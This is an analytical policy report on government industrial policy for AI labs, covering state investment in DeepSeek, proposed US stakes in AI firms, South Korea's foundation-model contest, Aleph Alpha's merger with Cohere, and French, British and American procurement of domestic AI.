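DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose open-weight models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the first round, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Many people had expected the Big Fund to lead the round. The national AI fund's 980 million yuan bought 0.28% of the company.

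The national fund got better terms than the size of its investment would suggest. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, states that all investors except the national fund had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner.

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in its second funding round, in October 2026. State investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round. Most of the state money came from state-owned companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, while the national fund again put in about 1 billion yuan. Tencent, a private company, invested 10 billion yuan in each round.

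DeepSeek was worth about 615.5 billion yuan after its second funding round, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The state investors' roughly 28.5 billion yuan therefore bought about 4.6% of the company. Including a small holding from the first round, Chinese state bodies own roughly 5% of DeepSeek.

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that the Chinese government runs its technology sector much as Alibaba runs a digital platform. It attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. She thinks it naive to see the state's investment in DeepSeek as simple support for a national champion. Alibaba has invested in several AI labs partly by giving them credit on its own cloud, which ties them to Alibaba. Similarly, she says, a state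 stake in DeepSeek can bring its models into line with the rest of the domestic supply chain. If DeepSeek designs its popular models to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, more developers will want those chips.

Critics of state investment say it sends money to a favoured company and brings the kind of waste and corruption found in China's earlier semiconductor funds. Zhang accepts that this happened but thinks the strategy has since changed.

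The list of shareholders partly supports Zhang's account. The state has spread its money across competing labs, and the second round brought in the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and two telephone operators, all possible suppliers or customers of DeepSeek. DeepSeek also did not need a rescue, since demand from investors led it to double its fundraising target. But there is little evidence that the state's shareholding influences the company's decisions. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 models to Huawei chips before the state bought in, and Liang still controls the company. The Information's sources also gave the rising price of Nvidia's best chips as one reason for the larger round, which suggests that DeepSeek still expects to buy them. Her account would be stronger if DeepSeek bought a larger share of its chips from Huawei after 2026 even when Nvidia's were available and better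 value.

Coordination can also waste money, since DeepSeek's research will be slower if the domestic chips are worse.

### American proposals for public stakes

The US government acquired 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 subsidy law, into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Intel valued the deal at $8.9 billion. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it gained a share of the profits but little formal control.

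According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, which would make the US government's holding worth more than $40 billion. Chip shares in general had also risen a lot. Since most of the money had already been promised to Intel as grants, converting it into a shareholding did more for taxpayers than for the company. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts about 20 companies in which the Trump administration holds shares, warrants or special voting rights.

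On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to citizens. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). That morning his former AI adviser David Sacks had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government.

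At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

The two plans could pay very different amounts. Sanders's office valued its fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year, which requires a return of nearly 5%. At the same rate, a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year. That payment would depend on profits, but OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so for some years a fund could raise cash only by selling its shares.

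Neither plan would give a lab new capital, since the government would take shares as a tax under one and accept them as a gift under the other. OpenAI might gain the government's goodwill. When the talks became public, the government was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a political move. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, said it would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval".

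Anthropic stayed out of the talks, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). By July, none of Anthropic, Google and Meta had indicated that it would join Altman's fund. Anthropic does not oppose the broader aim. It has argued in a paper for capital accounts that would give people a share of AI's gains.

A deal would probably need an act of Congress. At the end of October 2026, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected some public pension plans to profit from AI companies long before any of the proposals took effect. By early December, the federal government had not taken a stake in any AI lab. Americans who belong to those pension plans may therefore own part of Anthropic through an ordinary investment rather than industrial policy.

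### Public budgets beside private spending

Most of these programmes are small compared with the spending of one American lab. Elon Musk's xAI, which is smaller than OpenAI, lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, so it spent about $9.6 billion. At that rate, the UK's whole fund would last 26 days, India's five-year budget about seven weeks, and China's national fund, which is meant to last 13 years, less than a year. Only the EU's planned gigafactory fund would last much longer, at about two years. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, more than the EU's planned fund, and private investors supplied four fifths of it.

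The comparison matters most to a government that wants a frontier lab, but £5 million and free computing time can determine whether a ten-person start-up survives.

### An Airbus for AI

Middle-sized countries that cannot each afford a frontier lab might share one. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK combine their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company". The paper does not consider separate national champions viable. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, in 2025, and publicly funded research models went mostly unused. Foreign companies can also buy national champions, as the American chipmaker AMD did with Finland's Silo AI after it had benefited from a publicly funded supercomputer.

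Each country would nominate one organisation, either a private champion such as Mistral or Cohere or a public laboratory. The joint company would handle the expensive work that every country now repeats, chiefly pre-training, along with the brand and the product. Members would adapt the models to local languages, run them in local data centres and deal with the public in their own countries. Tan and colleagues compare these members to flag-carrying airlines, which fly planes that several countries built together. They propose starting with four labs and existing open models, and only later training a frontier model, which they estimate would cost $2 billion.

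The best argument for the plan is the shared fixed cost. A tenth of a $2 billion training run is $200 million, less than a third of the UK's fund. But the company would have to pay again for the next model, probably more, and keep paying for as long as it wanted to compete. Airbus also needed years of support, but its aircraft stay in service for decades, while a language model can fall behind within a year.

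Tan and colleagues want managers to follow customers' needs and "not political favor", but they expect member governments to take a strong interest in every decision. Airbus gave France final assembly, Germany the fuselage and Britain the wings, which kept each government committed. Pre-training is harder to divide, because it works best on one large cluster of chips with one team, and only one country can host it. The others would depend on that country's laws and electricity, and on its willingness to keep the service running in a crisis. They may well trust Canada or France more than the United States, but they would still be relying on a foreign government. Publishing the weights would reduce that dependence, since each member could keep running the last model it had received, but it would also make it harder for the joint company to earn the money to build the next one.

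## How governments choose which AI labs to back

Governments choose which domestic AI labs to support in different ways. South Korea is running a knockout contest, China assigned a few large companies a field each in 2017, and German politicians backed one promising start-up.

### South Korea's knockout contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a project in June 2025 to develop a domestic foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud (part of the country's largest search company), the phone operator SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the games company offshoot NC AI, and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to test their models at intervals and drop the weakest until two remained.

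Teams that stay in the contest get computing power. The ministry supplied each with about 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that renting 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million). Over that period, 1,000 processors give each team roughly 4.4 million GPU hours, more than four times the maximum the UK's fund offers a start-up. The ministry also bought training data for the teams to share.

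The second round had a maximum score of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. Of the benchmark points, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of a model's ability into one number. Ten of the user points came from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry chose at random from about 1,400 applicants.

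| Team | Second-round model | Intelligence Index | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | None | None | Out, January 2026 |
| NC AI | None | None | Out, January 2026 |
| Motif Technologies (joined February 2026) | Motif 3 | 47 | Out, August 2026 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | In the third round |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | In the third round |

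### What counts as built from scratch

NC AI was eliminated in January because it had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry eliminated it too, ruling that its model was not independent enough.

Naver's model could handle images and sound as well as text, using encoders that turn pictures and recordings into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken trained encoders from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In its defence, Naver said it had built the core language model itself and had chosen a standard component so that its system would work with others. The ministry allowed teams to borrow a published design but required them to train the weights themselves from scratch.

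Two of the surviving teams faced similar accusations. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, said Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese lab Zhipu, citing close similarities between some of the two models' weights. He apologised after Upstage showed its training records in public. Weights of the kind he compared can be similar even in unrelated models. Critics also noticed that SK Telecom had published code resembling DeepSeek's, but this code was for running a finished model, so it is weak evidence of who trained it.

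The ministry's rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't address the security concern very well. Alibaba cannot switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, so Naver's model would keep running in a dispute with China. The rule makes more sense if the aim is to have engineers in Korea who can build a replacement for any downloaded part that becomes outdated. Naver might also have found it harder to rule out hidden faults in weights it had not trained.

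### The team with the best benchmark score

After January the ministry was one team short, so it let Motif, a start-up with a small research staff, join late. In August it dropped Motif too. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and was the best model from outside the US and China.

Low scores from experts and users could outweigh Motif's lead on benchmarks. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, so Motif's lead over any rival there was worth at most 4 points. The gap was 2.4 points in the expert scores and 5 in the user scores, so a team that came last in both could fall up to 7.4 points behind a rival. The ministry did not publish each team's scores, but its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done slightly worse on usability and practical application. He praised SK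 Telecom and Upstage for practical experience that a small research company is less likely to have. SK Telecom already ran services at large scale, and Upstage had worked with the web portal Daum and a Korean chip designer.

Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Some people had suspected that teams were tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Motif was not reinstated, and in October the contest still had the same three teams.

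Weighting usefulness heavily is sensible if the government wants hospitals and tax offices to adopt the winning model, but harder to defend if the aim is to catch up with the world's best models, as the 95% target implied.

### A second programme before the first has finished

By August the ministry was reconsidering the contest. Newsway's *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (2026) reports that the ministry had already changed the format and criteria. In October it announced a separate frontier programme, to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and the rest would pay for training data, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Private investors have to match the state's investment.

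Ryu gives the reason in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것*. He says that companies and experts agreed Korea could not close the gap by dividing resources among competing teams, and that 1,000 processors each was too few. He calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies. The new aim is a model close to the best Chinese ones.

The contest will still choose its two winners, now in February 2027, but it is less clear what they will win. Ryu said the government had not decided whether to keep supporting them in the same way. He wants to give them some advantage in the frontier programme because they were led to expect support, but not so much that the money goes to the wrong firms. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts the older project has a future if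 the new one succeeds, since companies and public bodies would use the better model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry also needs smaller models that are cheap, fast and specialised.

In November the ministry's head of AI policy said that support would continue after the third round. He put the best index score at 63 for the US, 60 for China and 47 for South Korea (안, 2026, *AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*). Motif 3 had also scored 47 in August, so it was probably still the best Korean model, even though the contest had dropped it.

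### China's national team

In November 2017, China's Ministry of Science and Technology picked four companies for its "national team" and assigned each a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice technology. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and the ministry added ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei for basic software and hardware. Each company was supposed to build a platform in its field that smaller developers could use.

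The five original fields did not include language models, though voice came close. All five companies now make such models, but only Alibaba is clearly among the leaders. In October 2026, the South Korean government named Alibaba's and Moonshot AI's models as the Chinese open models it wanted to beat, according to ETNews's *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편* (2026). Moonshot and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023, and ByteDance, which makes the popular chatbot Doubao, was not one of the five.

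DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng that used machine learning to trade shares. By 2021 High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors for its own research, a year before the US stopped their sale to China. Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 and funded it from High-Flyer's profits. State investors joined in 2026, when the lab was already famous. A ministry listing future AI champions in 2017 would probably not have included a hedge fund.

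China's planners drew up the list in 2017, only five months after researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and few people anywhere foresaw what it would lead to. The planners' choices look better in the fields they assigned, since Baidu, which was given autonomous driving, went on to run one of the largest robotaxi services in the world. Alibaba was already one of China's biggest companies in 2017, so its later success is little evidence of the planners' foresight.

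The mistake also did little harm, because companies without the title could still build language models. Some of the chosen companies later financed companies the ministry had missed, as Tencent did with DeepSeek.

### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and for a while people called it Germany's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it raised money from SAP, Bosch, the media company Burda and Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The federal government warmly endorsed the company, but most of the money was private, so the government's support was more political than financial.

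Aleph Alpha then stopped trying to match the big general models and turned to helping companies and public bodies use AI, regardless of who built the model. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* compares the new business to a systems integrator, a firm that fits other companies' products together for a client.

Aleph Alpha did not give up on models altogether, and on 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English. Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, reports that the company trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland, and that it has 78 billion parameters but is cheap to run because it uses only about 3.5 billion for each word or part of a word. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), it is not the strongest open-weight model, and its appeal lies in its command of German and its compliance with European law. An infant-industry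 argument can support roughly this kind of modest aim.

By then Aleph Alpha had agreed to join Cohere, a Toronto lab that also sells mainly to businesses and governments. The two companies announced the deal in Berlin on 24 April 2026 and called it a merger, but *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (Mukherjee, Pasquini et al., 2026) calls it a purchase. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Handelsblatt valued the combined company at about $20 billion, which would make the Aleph Alpha shareholders' stake worth about $2 billion. If The Next Web is right that investors valued Aleph Alpha at about $3 billion in 2023, it had since lost about a third of its value, while Cohere's had roughly tripled in a year.

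Schwarz Group promised €500 million ($600 million) for Cohere's next funding round. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this "structured financing", a term that can cover loans or shares with special conditions. The combined company will offer its products on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud, so Schwarz may get some of the money back in cloud fees.

The digital ministers of Canada and Germany attended the announcement. The two countries had signed a Sovereign Technology Alliance earlier in the year, and the German minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Germany needed a path different from America's, "through partnerships". The German government is due to become an anchor customer, one whose orders are large and steady enough to persuade others to buy. Canada went further by agreeing in October to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere, in a round that could total $5 billion (Dina,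 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). The full $1.14 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company at the planned valuation. Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing there by 2030.

Under Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha, Germany is getting a second headquarters in Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and two senior posts for Aleph Alpha's managers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, spoke of "a Canadian-German champion". But Cohere's existing shareholders, who include Nvidia, will own most of the combined company. German ministries that want a supplier outside American control will depend on decisions made largely in Toronto.

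Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha had probably not closed by early December 2026. The companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September, and Cohere said then that the deal still needed final regulatory approval. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, expected it to close before the end of the year, but neither company has announced its completion.

### Picking winners when the target moves

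Each government's goals became outdated within a few years. South Korea aimed for 95% of the performance of the leading models and now hopes to come close to the Chinese ones. China divided AI fields among firms before it was clear that language models would matter more than any of those fields. Germany backed a rival to OpenAI that soon changed direction. A firm that suits a ministry's goal this year may therefore be unsuitable two years later.

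The Korean method has one advantage over the others, which is that it gives officials regular occasions to stop funding a company. The ministry dropped Naver, one of the country's most powerful technology companies, which would have been awkward without a published rule. The drawback is that a contest spreads scarce processors over several teams. Officials also learn only about the things they decided to score, and the contest can hurt the firms that lose. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), an industry official says people had worried from the start that customers would take elimination as a sign of weak technology.

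A government can hold a low-budget contest first and then put most of the money into one or two winners. Korea is moving towards a similar approach but did not say so at the start, and teams that commit their own engineers for 18 months need to know what the prize is.

DeepSeek's case suggests that which labs a government picks may matter less than what happens to the rest. The Chinese state had overlooked DeepSeek, but the lab could still buy processors, hire people and find users. If the 2017 list had come with exclusive contracts or limits on who could train models, that oversight would have done more harm.

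Three cases, all well known, cannot show much about how well governments choose labs. DeepSeek stands out because it succeeded, while other privately funded Chinese labs, such as 01.AI, gave up training large models of their own. Private investors also backed Aleph Alpha, so its retreat is weak evidence that officials choose worse than markets. Nobody knows what Upstage would have built without the government's processors, and the Korean contest is not over.

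The August result may eventually provide better evidence than any of these stories. Motif finished a few points behind the teams that stayed in, so comparing how they all do over the next two years would be closer to an experiment than is usually possible in industrial policy, although four teams is a very small sample.

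## Government contracts that favour domestic AI providers

The German government's part in the Cohere deal is mostly to buy the company's products. Buying from a firm is often an easier way to support it than giving it a grant, because governments already buy software. The government also gets a product it can use, which the firm has to deliver.

Trade rules limit how openly a government can favour its own firms. EU countries must treat bidders from other member states equally, and a World Trade Organization agreement gives bidders from the United States, Japan and some other countries similar rights in many contracts. Ministries therefore seldom announce that only domestic firms may bid, and more often set a security requirement that few foreign firms can meet, or start a small trial with a domestic supplier and then expand it. Defence purchases have wider exemptions from these rules.

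### What a contract gives besides money

Multi-year government contracts make a firm's income predictable, which helps it borrow and hire. But AI companies sometimes seek government contracts that pay almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, presumably hoping that officials would get used to the products and agencies would later renew at a higher price.

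French public spending on AI has also been small. *Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report by three government inspectorates, puts 2023–2025 spending at €8.7 million for the state's digital directorate (DINUM), €26.2 million for the ministries and €18.7 million for the public employment service, or about €18 million a year for all suppliers together. Mistral is worth more than €21 billion, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026).

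The French state is probably useful to Mistral mainly as a reference customer, whose example reassures new buyers. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), a page on the company's website, describes a plan to equip 10,000 civil servants with its tools and an eventual goal of reaching all 5.7 million. A bank or another country's government that doubts whether a young lab can serve a large organisation can ask French officials how the rollout went.

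Public customers also push suppliers to pass security checks that other buyers trust. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under a demanding scheme, SecNumCloud. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine : Numspot étend son partenariat avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the French cloud company NumSpot worked with Mistral for Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, and now plans to offer a certified platform with Mistral's models to other public bodies and regulated companies. A branch of Caisse des Dépôts helped to found NumSpot, so the state was involved in the original sale as both buyer and supplier.

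### Police data and Chinese facial recognition

A contract can also give a firm data that it could not buy. Chinese police forces, for example, hold huge amounts of street video, and a firm that analyses it for them may be able to reuse the video, or algorithms trained on it, in products for shops. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured the effect of such access among Chinese makers of facial-recognition software.

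The researchers identified 7,837 such firms and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. About 1,100 of the firms had won at least one contract. The researchers used the government's register of new software to see what the firms went on to make. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network on them to separate software for commercial customers from software for the government.

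Firms that win police contracts probably differ from firms that do not, so the study mainly compares winners with each other. It classes a firm's first police contract as data-rich if the area had more modern surveillance cameras per resident than the median at the time, and as data-scarce otherwise. In the sample, 387 firms started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. The study compares how much each group's output changed after the contract.

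Three years after receiving their contracts, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial software products than their earlier output and the general trend would predict, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products, equal to 20% of the firms' output before the contract, is the estimated effect of the extra data. The margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the gap was smaller and uneven in the first two years. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products (52%), so the police work did not use up the staff and money they needed for commercial products.

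The researchers tested whether data-rich contracts helped firms in ways other than by providing data. The result did not change when they controlled for the contract's value, the area's wealth and the type of work. It also did not change when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be worth most, or contracts in a firm's home province. The effect also held for firms whose parent company already had a government contract and which would therefore gain less reputation from another one. More firms bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower, which suggests that they expected benefits beyond the payment.

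The researchers used the number of cameras to infer the data each firm received, which they did not observe directly. They counted products, which is a weak measure of profits. Their neural network also put only 72% of test products in the right customer group, although stricter sorting gave similar results. The comparison leaves out the firms that never won a contract, about six in every seven. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to particular firms could discourage others from entering the market. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), adds that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation and infringe civil liberties.

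The result may not carry over to language models. Developers train these mostly on public text and code, so a ministry's files help them much less than street video helps a facial-recognition firm. Confidentiality rules also keep most files inside the ministry. A supplier could learn from how officials use its model, but there has been little use so far. DINUM's *L'Assistant* reports that the French government's chatbot received just over half a million messages from 10,000 users in its first six months, which is about two per user per week and fewer in total than ChatGPT receives in a minute.

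Specialised work is closer to the Chinese case. The French tax office will use Mistral's AI to look for possible fraud and check discrepancies in tax returns, according to *France's tax office turns to AI after major hack* (McCulloch, 2026). Tax secrecy will presumably keep the returns inside the tax office, but Mistral's engineers will learn how to build such a system, and banks and insurers might buy one. Beraja and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning in firms with data-rich contracts, which also produced more software for storing and managing data.

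### France's chatbot for civil servants

France began with a small trial. The Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), an agreement between the finance ministry and DINUM, describes a partnership with Mistral to test the company's proprietary models in government services until June 2026. The models ran on servers that met the SecNumCloud standard, in collaboration with the French cloud company Outscale. The ministry's share of the cost could not exceed €129,849. DINUM was to place orders through its available contracts and agreements, and the document mentions no competing model.

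After a trial that gave 10,000 officials a licence, the French government extended the chatbot, which Mistral had helped to develop, to about a million state employees on 16 June 2026. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI the same day. According to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), this is investment in infrastructure, research and companies, not the price of the chatbot. Lecornu also announced that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision.

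*ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that French officials may no longer use tools such as ChatGPT. The ban is probably less firm than it sounds, because DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), which sets out how state employees should use AI, has no regulatory force in itself. A binding rule would have to come from elsewhere, such as an official's own ministry.

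La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reports that by October the government was considering limits on officials' use of AI, because paying by the token (a word or part of a word) was driving up its bills. A provider paid this way has a less steady income than one paid a fixed yearly fee.

The French armed forces ministry announced a separate agreement with Mistral in January 2026. It covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Army Recognition reports that the agreement lasts three years. As a framework agreement, it sets the terms for later orders, so Mistral's income will depend on how much these bodies buy. The argument for a domestic supplier as insurance is strongest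 for the military, since an army may need its software most during a dispute with the country that could cut it off.

### British and American purchasing

In September 2026 the British government announced a £100 million scheme to buy from domestic AI start-ups. The scheme is a fifth of the size of the government's investment fund. If the average order were £2 million, it would reach 50 firms, and one order could exceed all the other sales of a ten-person company. Officials may also learn more about a start-up by buying from it than by taking a small shareholding, since they find out whether the product works.

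The government will have to decide which start-ups count as domestic. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling argues that the investment fund handled this badly. His campaign group, The New Contract, found through freedom-of-information requests that more than a third of the companies the fund backed were American-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to its support. A purchasing contract could improve on this by letting the government cancel, or keep a copy of the software, if a foreign company buys the supplier.

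The United States favours domestic AI as a general policy. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, told them to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the country. The guidance sets no target or price margin. It also tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, and bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. This restriction removes much of the benefit that Chinese facial-recognition firms gained from government contracts. The United States has separate rules against Chinese models.

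A preference for domestic AI models limits a government's choice more in France than in the United States. An American agency that buys only American models can choose among those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others, which include the best in the world. France has only one large developer of general-purpose models. French firms can compete to host a model or build software around it, but a ministry that insists on a French model has little choice.

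### What a preference costs

Fewer bidders usually means a higher price. Suppose that each bidder's cost of doing a job is equally likely to be anything between €8 million and €12 million, and that the cheapest bidder wins at a price just under the second-cheapest firm's cost. With five bidders, the price averages about €9.3 million. If a nationality rule leaves only two, the average rises to about €10.7 million, or 14% more. With a single bidder, the price is limited only by what the ministry is willing to pay.

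Giving domestic firms a price preference usually costs a government less than excluding foreign bidders. With a 20% margin, a ministry treats a foreign bid of €10 million as if it were €12 million, so a domestic firm wins with any bid below €12 million. The ministry pays at most €2 million extra, and the domestic firm still has to keep its price down. The US government uses this method when buying many manufactured goods.

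Once officials have connected their databases to one model and got used to it, switching suppliers is expensive, so the supplier can raise its price by nearly as much as switching would cost. Foreign suppliers can do this too. Darling, who wants Britain to buy more from domestic firms, cites a finding by the British competition authority that restrictive licensing in the cloud market, which Amazon and Microsoft dominate, costs the country at least £500 million a year. The government would find a domestic champion easier to regulate, but ministers may be reluctant to regulate a company they have promoted strictly.

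Officials may also get a weaker tool. FrenchWeb reported in October that Mistral's newest model, Large 4, was competitive with Chinese open models on several tasks but not yet as good as the best American systems. The French government surveyed officials in the finance and justice ministries about its chatbot, and DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), the evaluation by its modernisation directorate, gives the results:

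| Survey result | Share of testers |
|---|---|
| Find the assistant useful for their job | 75% |
| Would recommend it to a colleague | 65% |
| Think other generative AI meets their needs better | 57% |
| Use non-sovereign tools such as ChatGPT less at work because of it | 56% |

Most testers liked the chatbot, but most also thought its competitors were better. The programme still met one of its aims, since fewer officials were putting government work into foreign chatbots. Senior staff made up 86% of the sample, so the figures may not hold for the whole civil service.

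The directorate also timed about 30 volunteers on two tasks. With the chatbot they answered a chain of emails in 19 minutes instead of 21, and summarised a six-page document in 28 minutes instead of 33. Independent markers gave their work about one point more out of 20. The evaluation warns against generalising from such a small group. It compared the chatbot only with working without AI, so it does not measure how much time officials lose by not having an American model.

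The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticises France for putting sovereignty ahead of productivity in its wider move away from American software without publishing a productivity case. *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026) criticises the state for choosing a chatbot that serves its staff badly. The survey gives this some support, but a ministry can reasonably accept a weaker tool for confidential work. That choice would be harder to justify for work on public documents, where a leak does little harm.

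Under the finance ministry's agreement, feedback from the trial was to guide purchases from mid-2026. But the final questionnaire went out in June, the same month the government opened the chatbot to everyone, so its results probably had little influence on that decision.

### Open tenders and open-source rules

French officials have also used more open methods. DINUM's *IA : L'État lance un appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2025) invited companies to put forward generative AI products that could meet public-sector needs. Through such a call, officials can learn what is available before they write a tender, without committing the government to buy anything.

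A trial with one supplier can give that supplier an advantage in the tender that follows. Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026) explains that French universities have been testing Mistral's models to work out what to ask for in a later framework contract, which could go to one supplier or several. Staff who have used only one product may write requirements that describe it. EU law requires buyers to prevent a firm that helped to prepare a tender from gaining an unfair advantage. Testing two or three models side by side would address the problem earlier, and would add little cost if each trial were as cheap as the finance ministry's.

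Buying the parts separately also makes it easier to leave a supplier. DINUM's chatbot is an interface that connects to a language model, so in principle the government could replace the model without moving a million people to a new product. Letier and colleagues recommend standard contract clauses that guarantee that the buyer owns its data and can switch suppliers.

These benefits are limited because the trial used Mistral's proprietary models, which the government cannot simply ask another company to run. With an open-weight model, it could invite several companies to bid for the hosting, and keep the model if the developer failed or was bought by a foreign firm. Mistral promised to publish the weights of Large 4 on 27 October 2026.

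France introduced an earlier open-source rule in September 2012, when its prime minister signed a circular promoting free software throughout the administration (ESP Wiki, *Harvard 2019 study on government technology policy effects*). In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Nagle (2019) compared subsequent changes in France with changes in the rest of the EU over the same period. As a second check, he built a "synthetic" France, a weighted mix of other EU countries that had followed a similar path before the rule.

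Nagle estimated that the rule led French programmers to make nearly 600,000 more contributions to open-source projects each year. He also found that the founding of IT start-ups rose by 9–18% a year and the number of companies using open-source software by 0.6–5.4%. Darling cites the start-up figure as an annual rise in tech start-ups, which could be read as growth in their total number. Nagle's figure is about new firms, and it most naturally means that France gained 9–18% more of them each year than it would have without the rule.

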